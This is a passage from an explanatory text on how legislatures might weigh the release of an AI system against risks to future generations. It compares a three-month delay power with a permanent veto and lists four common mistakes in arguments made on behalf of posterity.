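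The power to make proposals is too weak for the referendum case, because the laboratory might release the system before the legislature debated one. A power to delay would work better, since the benefit of caution comes from what the assessors would learn during the year. Suppose the advocate can demand the laboratory's evidence and delay the release for three months, after which parliament must vote. The majority would have to wait, but its representatives would still decide. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that no elected parliament should be able to accept an extra 1% risk for later generations. But a permanent veto would make the advocate one of Dahl's guardians, and people in 2150 could not remove her either.

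### Four common mistakes

A reader can often spot a bad argument about posterity from the way somebody words it.

- Counting a majority as unanimity. Ministers start writing "the people have consented" or "humanity has decided", when what happened is that 62% of the voters in one country said yes. A good check is to ask them to list the people who did not agree, beginning with the 38%.
- Letting interested parties speak for the unborn. An investor who gets paid on the day of release explains that future generations will be grateful for it. A minister with an election in six months says the same. They may be right, but they need evidence that would convince somebody with nothing to gain. The same applies to a company that sells safety tests and thinks posterity would want more of them.
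- Treating silence as consent. This usually appears as a line in a consultation report: "We received no objections on behalf of future generations." Unless the government paid someone to look for objections, the line is worthless.
- Using posterity to excuse any refusal. A board says that it owes caution to later generations, but sets no date for another look and names no finding that would change its mind. It may simply want to protect an older product, or avoid blame. A board that means it can say which tests the system has to pass, and will release the system when it passes them.
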